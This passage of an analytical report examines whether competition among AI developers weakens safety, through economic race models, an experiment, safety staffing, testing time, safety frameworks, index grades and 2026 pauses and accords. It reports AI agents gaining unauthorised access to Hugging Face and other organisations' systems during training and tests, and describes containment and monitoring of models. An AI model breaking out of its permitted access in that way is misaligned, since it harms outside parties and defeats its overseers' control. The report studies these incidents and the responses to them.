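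Rendall and his co-authors answer that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking as it falls further behind, and then either accepting American terms or being disarmed without unacceptable losses. It also depends on the American leadership using its lead to work on safety, a subject in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. They share Hadshar and Davidson's worry that a monopoly could help someone seize power at home.

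The defence works better for chip controls than for slogans about dominance. A government can refuse to sell advanced chips for fear of misuse without announcing that it seeks global dominance, and the refusal slows a rival just as much. The announcement only gives the rival a stronger reason to catch up. The controls still have a drawback, because Chinese leaders would probably suspect a bid for dominance even if no American official mentioned one.

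Rendall and his co-authors think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI itself fail. Such research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it. Neither government would have to decide beforehand whether the other was racing, though each would have to accept that the other might deploy it first.

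## Whether the models of a race agree once their assumptions change

People who agree that a race is under way can still disagree about how dangerous it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add to the danger, but they assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the team with the highest score always wins. Economists who changed these assumptions got different answers, including on whether extra teams make a race more dangerous.

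### When the least careful developer sets the danger

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that each player builds its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past some unknown point, a catastrophe kills everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the least careful player.

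A player that is more careful than a rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions until they match the rival's. In equilibrium all players choose the same restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines them. In this model, a company founded to be more careful than the others ends up as careless as its rivals.

Polborn counts survival without the prize as 0, a catastrophe as −1 and the prize as *π*, so a prize of 0.1 means that winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. Decisiveness is *α*. When *α* is 1, a player twice as strong as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. When *α* is 30, a player only 10 per cent stronger wins 95 per cent of the time.

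With *N* players, a player that loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. If this sets off the catastrophe, the player loses its life (1) and its expected share of the prize (*π*/*N*). Players therefore stay where they are only if

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *απ*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*

The right-hand side, *ε*, is the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls when the restrictions loosen by 1 per cent. If that loosening would cut the chance of survival from 60 per cent to 58.8 per cent, *ε* is 2. The left-hand side is the incentive to take risks. With two players, a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 1, it is 0.25 × 0.1/1.05, or about 0.024.

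Polborn also works through a case in which the danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. His formula then gives these chances of catastrophe for a prize of 0.1:

| Players | Pull towards risk, decisiveness 1 | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 1 | Chance of catastrophe, decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 39% |
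| 10 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 21% |

Two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes the players a little more careful. In a larger field, a small gain in strength is less likely to put a player ahead of everyone else, but a player that dies loses just as much. Armstrong and colleagues usually get the opposite result because a careless team in their model does harm only if it wins.

Decisiveness matters far more than the number of rivals. Raising decisiveness from 1 to 30 multiplies the danger by 18 for two players, even though they still value the prize at only a tenth of their lives. Going from two players to ten roughly halves the danger in the last column.

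Polborn's result that extra rivals make players safer holds only if the prize is worth no more than 1. If it is worth 10, the pull towards risk at a decisiveness of 1 is 0.42 with two players, 0.51 with three and 0.45 with ten, so adding a third player increases it. Polborn thinks the condition is mild because almost nobody would accept an even gamble between a prize and death. That is plausible for a person, but less so for a company or state that considers defeat nearly as bad as disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a prize of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and the equivalent prize grows without limit as enmity approaches 1. The result therefore requires players to see losing as at least as close to winning as to catastrophe.

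Dropping every restriction is also always an equilibrium. If each player expects the others to be as reckless as possible, its own restraint saves nobody and loses it the contest. Polborn compares the safest equilibria and argues that players would settle on them, since only they survive if players move in turn. Companies that train models in secret don't move in turn, so they have less reason to expect the safest outcome. In a later model by Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, firms shift from safety to speed as their number grows.

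### When firms can see each other stop

Polborn's players choose once, but real developers can watch each other and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at Davos and ask why two firms that would both like to stop might keep going. Each firm in their model improves its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and the level of danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits.

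If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go. To find it, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that believes its rival is about to stop. At first the firm would carry on anyway, because it could take some of the rival's customers. Later the danger outweighs that gain. From then on, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so either firm can end the race alone. There is also a lower limit, because the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. (Their monopolist is a firm whose rival never leaves the starting line.)

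In one of their examples, progress raises a firm's profits by 30 per cent a year apart from any gain in market share, and a firm that is a year ahead has 73 per cent of the market. The danger starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent a year. Their formulas then put the lower limit at 1.9 years, with a 44 per cent chance of disaster, and the upper limit at 3.5 years, with a 78 per cent chance. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, both would stop after one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Rivalry accounts for most of the danger in this example, but firms that count only their own profits run a serious risk even without it.

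The gap between the limits depends on the kind of market. In another example, the firms compete over how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. The limits are 0.51 and 0.59, so a rival pushes the technology at most 15 per cent further than a monopolist would. Both examples use illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured which market the AI industry resembles more.

### Slow news and low trust

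The upper limit fails if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which disaster happens after one year on average if the firms keep going. On a scale set by current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never responds is worth 0.74. Both firms would stop immediately if each could see at once that the other had stopped, but if the news is slow, each may decide that the rival won't notice in time, and never stopping becomes an equilibrium.

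In this example, however, never stopping is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to find out that its rival has stopped. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance that the rival will notice before the disaster justifies stopping first.

Lack of trust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. When news takes two years on average, their formulas give these results for the same example:

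- **If each firm sees less than a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop**, both race until the disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between 9 and 17 per cent**, stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria.
- **Above 17 per cent**, a firm may be willing to stop first. If the chance is 50 per cent, two firms that are both willing to stop will race for ever no more than 4 per cent of the time.

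So "low trust" has to mean very low trust here. But the firms also expect disaster within about a year, which gives them a strong reason to risk trusting each other. If the disaster took 20 months on average, the formulas imply that a firm would need a 38 per cent chance that its rival was willing to stop before it would stop too. Firms that consider the danger smaller need more trust before they will stop, so an early agreement is harder to reach than a late one.

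Faster news can even keep firms from stopping. Suppose each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months, the firms can agree on a date and both stop. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, such an agreement fails, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, it arrives fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

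These results also depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the best model stays dangerous after development ends, Fudenberg and Koh find that only the growth of the danger restrains firms. Suppose firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and the danger is rising by 5 percentage points a year. If the danger is now 10 per cent a year, a firm stops once another year of progress would add less than 25 per cent to its profits. If the danger is 40 per cent, the firm continues until the gain falls below 10 per cent, because it will probably be ruined anyway and has little left to protect.

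### When firms can slow down and speed up again

The executives who called for restraint in September 2026 asked for something milder than stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written later that month, two firms can choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed share of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the best model is ahead of safety knowledge, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. Firms are "pacing" if they advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

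Whether the firms pace or race depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. Each firm's profits then grow faster by 0.5 when both race than when both pace. If the danger is below 0.5, the firms value this extra growth more than safety, and they do not pace forever in any equilibrium of the simple kind that the paper mainly studies.

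A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, 1.0, because it loses the full benefit of its own progress. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the danger is above 1.0. Above that level, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever happens.

When danger is between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a danger of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both would rather pace. But in one of the paper's examples, a slightly more advanced firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 instead of 0.345. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. A government could help a good deal without forcing firms to act against their interests, because it would only have to convince each firm that the other will slow down too.

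Faster safety research can also change the outcome. At a constant danger of 0.3, the firms in this example race if safety advances at half of top speed. If safety advances at 90 per cent of top speed, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms then lose little growth by pacing.

The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. A danger of 0.3 might be too low to make them slow down and still be intolerable to the public, so the cutoffs can't be used to judge when firms should slow down.

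Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest models stay hidden inside the company for a while before release, so a firm that breaks an agreement can race unseen until then. If the agreed pace is half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm is three months ahead when its rival finds out. When the danger is low, the firms won't pace however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can pace despite any delay. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short. This supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, as a possible evaluator.

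### What rivals know about each other's progress

Evaluators might also reveal how far each company has got. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but their result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of that model for two states, but a higher score only improves the odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 on the model's scale wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 5 and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is 50.

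States that learn they are far apart in ability compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. But states that learn they are close cut safety sharply, because a small advantage could settle the contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of ability is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, since otherwise the calming effect is stronger.

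The race to build an atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can keep a state racing. American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the government did not know how much progress Germany had made. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The models reach different conclusions about information partly because they cover different kinds of it. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when rivals know each other's ability, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a firm can see whether its rival has slowed down. If a law made companies publish test scores, a laggard might therefore learn that it is close enough to the leader to gamble, whereas inspectors who confirmed that a rival had paused would give a company a reason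 to pause as well.

### An experiment with a race but no control group

All of these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simplified race. In each round, each member of a pair chose either to develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move 1.5 steps for a higher payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, and only if that participant won or tied. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

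The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the risk could reach 90 per cent as when it could reach 60 per cent. Participants who were more willing to gamble in a separate task were not significantly more likely to choose unsafe development.

The two researchers then looked for other patterns. Their main regression covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that participants responded to their rivals. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 80 to 90 per cent. This fits the middle range in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each firm does best by matching the other.

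The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just played unsafe, the estimate slightly links being ahead, not behind, with more risk. The researchers also found this pattern after their original hypotheses failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

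Every participant in the study had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe development paid more in each round, and people playing alone might often have chosen it too. The experiment also left out the shared hazard, because each participant's risks threatened nobody else.

### The models side by side

In models that allow a comparison with a lone developer, adding one rival increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. The models differ on the effect of adding a third developer or more.

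| Model | Key assumption | Effect of adding rivals | Effect of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's carelessness matters, and the highest score always wins | Usually more danger | Knowing teams' skill adds danger |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources between speed and safety | More danger if total resources are fixed | Rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a safer course |
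| Gan | Developers want a prize and bear only part of the danger they add | More danger | Immediate publication of discoveries slows the race |
| Polborn | The least careful player sets the danger | Two rivals are worst if the prize is worth no more than survival | Moving in turn removes the most reckless equilibrium |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A higher score only improves the odds of winning | Two states only | Knowing a rival's ability reduces danger unless the race is highly decisive |
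| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Danger ends when both firms stop | A second firm takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would | Faster news of a stop usually helps, but can hurt when trust is low |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety | Two firms only | Hidden models make pacing harder when the danger is moderate |

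## Whether developers' safety work has shrunk as competition has grown

AI companies have more rivals than they had in 2022, and much more money at stake. If competition erodes safety, there should be some sign of it in whom developers employ, how long they test their models and what they promise. The evidence is incomplete, and most of it comes from developers, their former staff and campaigners for regulation, all of whom have an interest in what it shows.

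### Staff and spending

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power. That August a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI had left.

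As ChatGPT's success turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a product company, it cut back on safety work it had promised. But the industry lost less than OpenAI did, because Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research. When one developer's safety staff shrinks, a rival may have hired the people who left.

More recently, by contrast, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. These numbers come from Anthropic and are not enough to work out what share of its researchers work on safety.

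Spending is even harder to judge, because these companies are growing so quickly. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its spending on computing rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. These totals do not show how much went to safety research. Even if safety research's share of the computing bill had halved, spending on it would have nearly doubled.

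After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to monitor its models much more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20 per cent. Scott Alexander's estimate of a 1 per cent burden from safety work covered testing and the friction around it, but not constant supervision of models at work. If the 20 per cent figure is right, OpenAI greatly increased its safety work in a fiercely competitive market, and a rival can save a good deal of computing by not doing the same.

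### Time for testing

The best-known evidence that competition has reduced safety work concerns testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to give its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, after allowing months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said the work had taken six months. The newspaper's sources, mostly anonymous, blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

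That reply has some force. An automated test can do in an afternoon what once took a team a week, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a developer does. But fewer days also leave people less time to think about the results, and testers find some dangerous abilities only after learning how to bring them out.

In 2026 some developers waited longer before releasing models. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, though a few trusted organisations had access from April (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners before releasing it to the public in July, but *AISN #77* (Hiscott,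 Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that it did so because the American government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The GPT-5.6 delay is therefore evidence of what a government can obtain, and we can learn little from it about what developers do when left to compete.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that new models could develop so quickly that it might lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. The danger Anthropic described comes from AI that helps to build its successors, so a developer without rivals might face it too.

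Developers also differ in how promptly they publish a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and known dangers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Each delay meant people were using the model before outsiders could read how its maker had tested it. The delays could mean that testing was rushed, or that companies finished their tests on time and were slow to write them up. The analysis of 857 releases cited by Thorbecke found that safety reports remain rare across the industry.

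### Safety frameworks and their escape clauses

The sceptics' best evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By the summer of 2026, five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The four without a full framework were Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France.

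Amodei says that competition for staff helps to spread such practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He also grants that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". His account is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can choose almost any employer in the industry, but he is describing the success of his own strategy. Governments also played a part by persuading 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute links the latest round of updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

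The commitments in developers' safety frameworks have weakened as the frameworks have spread. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Under the policy that took effect in February 2026, it promises a delay only while it believes it has a "significant lead". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

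OpenAI had already added a similar condition in April 2025, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

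These clauses are the most direct evidence in this debate, because the companies themselves name competitors as a reason to do less. They also match the reasoning in Polborn's model, in which a careful player sees no point in restraint once a careless one has determined the level of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four developers cite their competitors.

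There are two reasons to judge the clauses less harshly. If a company would never have kept an unconditional promise, replacing it with an honest one does no harm and helps outsiders plan. A conditional promise can also help rivals cooperate, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm slows down if it expects the other to. But OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards when a rival has weak ones, without obliging OpenAI to strengthen its own when a rival does better. This only protects OpenAI from being more careful than everyone else. A clause that worked in both directions would also give rivals a reason to be careful.

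A company's conduct can also differ from the wording of its policy. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the second half of 2026, when it could have looked for rivals with weaker ones. Russell said in July that AI companies were planning to release their new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". About two months later, OpenAI cancelled a release on safety grounds.

### What the grades measure

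The AI Safety Index tries to put all this into a single grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts grade each developer in each area. The summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, before the incidents and pauses of that summer. These are some of the grades on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard:

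| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
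| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Four of the eight developers in both editions got a lower overall grade than six months earlier, and only Meta got a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that the companies' voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

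The changes in score are smaller than the letter grades suggest. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 of a point, and Meta gained its D+ by the same margin. The experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and small differences in their judgement could produce changes of this size. xAI and DeepSeek fell further below the boundary, but NDTV reports that those two, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. These four developers have the lowest scores. Not answering may be a fair reason for a low grade in openness, but it makes the grade a worse guide to what happens inside the company. Mistral also objected that the institute's method does not suit developers who let anyone download and modify their models.

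The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the panel, whose members include prominent critics of the industry such as Russell. That may make the grades harsh, but they can still reveal a trend if the panel is equally harsh every time. A bigger problem is that the standard itself may rise. The panel grades developers against what it thinks their models require, so a developer whose safety work doubled while its models became twice as dangerous could keep the same grade. That is appropriate if safety has to keep pace with capability, but it makes the grades a poor measure of whether the amount of safety work has shrunk.

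The developers closest to the front score best in the ranking, although they compete with one another most intensely. This counts against the view that competition simply drives out safety. But it fits the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that weak teams have the strongest reason to gamble. The leaders could also score better because they have more money.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during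 tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI has since changed how it works. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its frontier models without live internet access, requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases. It has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before they continue it.

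Whether a pause after an incident shows caution or a lack of it depends on what the developer would have lost by not pausing. OpenAI paused under wide scrutiny, after the break-in had shown that its precautions were too weak for models it was already running. The company now says that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its models.

The more pressure a developer is under to pause after an incident like this, the less an outsider can learn about its character from the pause, although the pause makes people safer either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful, and that a careful developer has such an incident in one year out of 20 and a careless one in one year out of two. An outsider who hears of an incident should then put the chance that the developer is careful at 9 per cent. If careful developers always pause afterwards, and careless ones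 do so four times in five because regulators and customers demand it, news of a pause raises the estimate only to 11 per cent. If careless developers paused just one time in five, it would rise to 33 per cent.

A developer that stops before any public harm gives stronger evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in its own tests. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's statement that the delay was not a response to any incident and would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

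Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic did slow down, at least to a degree, by pausing pretraining for six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which supports the sceptics. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

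Tech Trenches is not impressed by the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October of a delay of "more than a month", which its prospectus listed as a business risk, and it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

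The delay probably has only a modest effect on Anthropic's pace. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay removed six weeks of progress in a year, the pace would still be about 1.8 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

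A pause that outsiders cannot check also does little to slow anyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm stops because it can see that its rival has stopped. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended its own training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has begun to publish a measure of its models' progress, which might let developers compare their positions, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

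According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI proposed common standards hours after Amodei's announcement so that developers who take more precautions would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI evidently thinks that caution can put it behind its competitors. The pauses show that competition did not prevent two leading developers from stopping some work for weeks at a time, but they are little evidence about longer stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development, which no company has offered.

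### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The agreement fills a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of protection that each company accepted:

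- **Controls on the models.** The company monitors them during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not get into computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that this monitoring works and fixes what does not.
- **An outside auditor** judges independently whether the controls and the monitoring work.
- **An independent committee of the board** reads the audit reports and makes the company deal with the problems.

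The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not cover developers that did not sign, including those in China, and does not limit the speed of development. Gan's model implies that safety audits of this kind would not slow a race. They could still reveal a company that was neglecting safety, if the auditors have enough access and can report what they find.

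How much outside evaluators will see is already in dispute. In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

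These terms are much stricter than any OpenAI accepted in 2025, but they leave it a good deal of control over what the public hears. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if the government required them.

So far the accord is mainly evidence of what the companies were willing to sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. A government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities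 of AI in early February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### What would separate competition from everything else

Every change in these measures has several possible causes. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of strong rivals grew, but so did the companies' revenue, their models' abilities, government attention and public alarm. More revenue raises total spending on safety, more dangerous models need more testing, and legal deadlines lead to more documents. A developer may therefore do more safety work than before but less than it would have done without rivals.

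There is also no comparison group for measuring the effect of competition, because every frontier developer has competitors. The closest case to a developer without competitors is OpenAI in late 2022 and early 2023, when it was well ahead and spent months testing GPT-4. But that is one company and one model, and testers were still inventing their methods.

Even without an experiment, developers could settle the dispute about totals and shares year by year if they reported the share of staff time and computing power that goes to safety, using a common definition and an outside auditor. They would have to agree on which work counts, since stopping a model from inventing facts both makes it safer and improves the product.

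Researchers could also study sudden increases in competition, such as when a rival releases a strong model without warning. The timing of these releases is unrelated to how safe another developer's next model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer usually tests its main models for 40 days, and that this falls to 25 after a rival's surprise release, while its testing of products that face no new rival falls from 30 days to 28. Two of the 15 lost days probably reflect faster testing in general, which leaves 13 as a reasonable estimate of the effect of competition. Repeating this for many releases and several developers would show whether the pattern was real.

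To find out whether developers have cut back their safety testing, somebody would need the date each model finished training, its release date and a log of the tests in between. The assessors now working inside OpenAI might be able to collect such records there. Documents in which managers explain why they shortened a test would be more direct evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel the companies to hand over documents and their executives to testify.

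## Whether customers, courts and insurers punish carelessness

A developer has a selfish reason to test a model thoroughly if carelessness would cost it more than testing. Customers can impose that cost by leaving, courts by awarding damages, and insurers by raising premiums or refusing cover. The argument that competition rewards caution depends on these penalties being large and on rivalry not shrinking them.

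### What a good name is worth

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm keeps its promises in a market without courts. Buyers in their model cannot judge a product's quality until they have paid for it, so a firm can always save money by selling something worse than it promised. It can do this only once, because its customers then leave. A firm that cares only about money stays honest as long as the future profit it would lose is worth more today than the saving.

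Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $2 billion a year above its costs. If it discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, the whole stream is worth $20 billion today. Skipping some safety tests would end that stream if customers found out, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they would. The expected loss is $6 billion, so the developer runs the tests unless skipping them saves more than that. (In the original model every customer finds out. The 30 per cent allows for secrets.)

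If new rivals force prices down and halve the developer's margin, the expected loss falls to $3 billion, and a shortcut that saves $4 billion becomes worth taking. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the firm has no future profit to lose, and Klein and Leffler show that it always cheats. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, and the better product disappears.

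A race can weaken the incentive to be careful even when profit margins are healthy. A developer that expects one company to win the whole market within three years has only three years of ordinary profit to protect, worth about $5 billion today. Its expected loss from a scandal is then about $1.5 billion.

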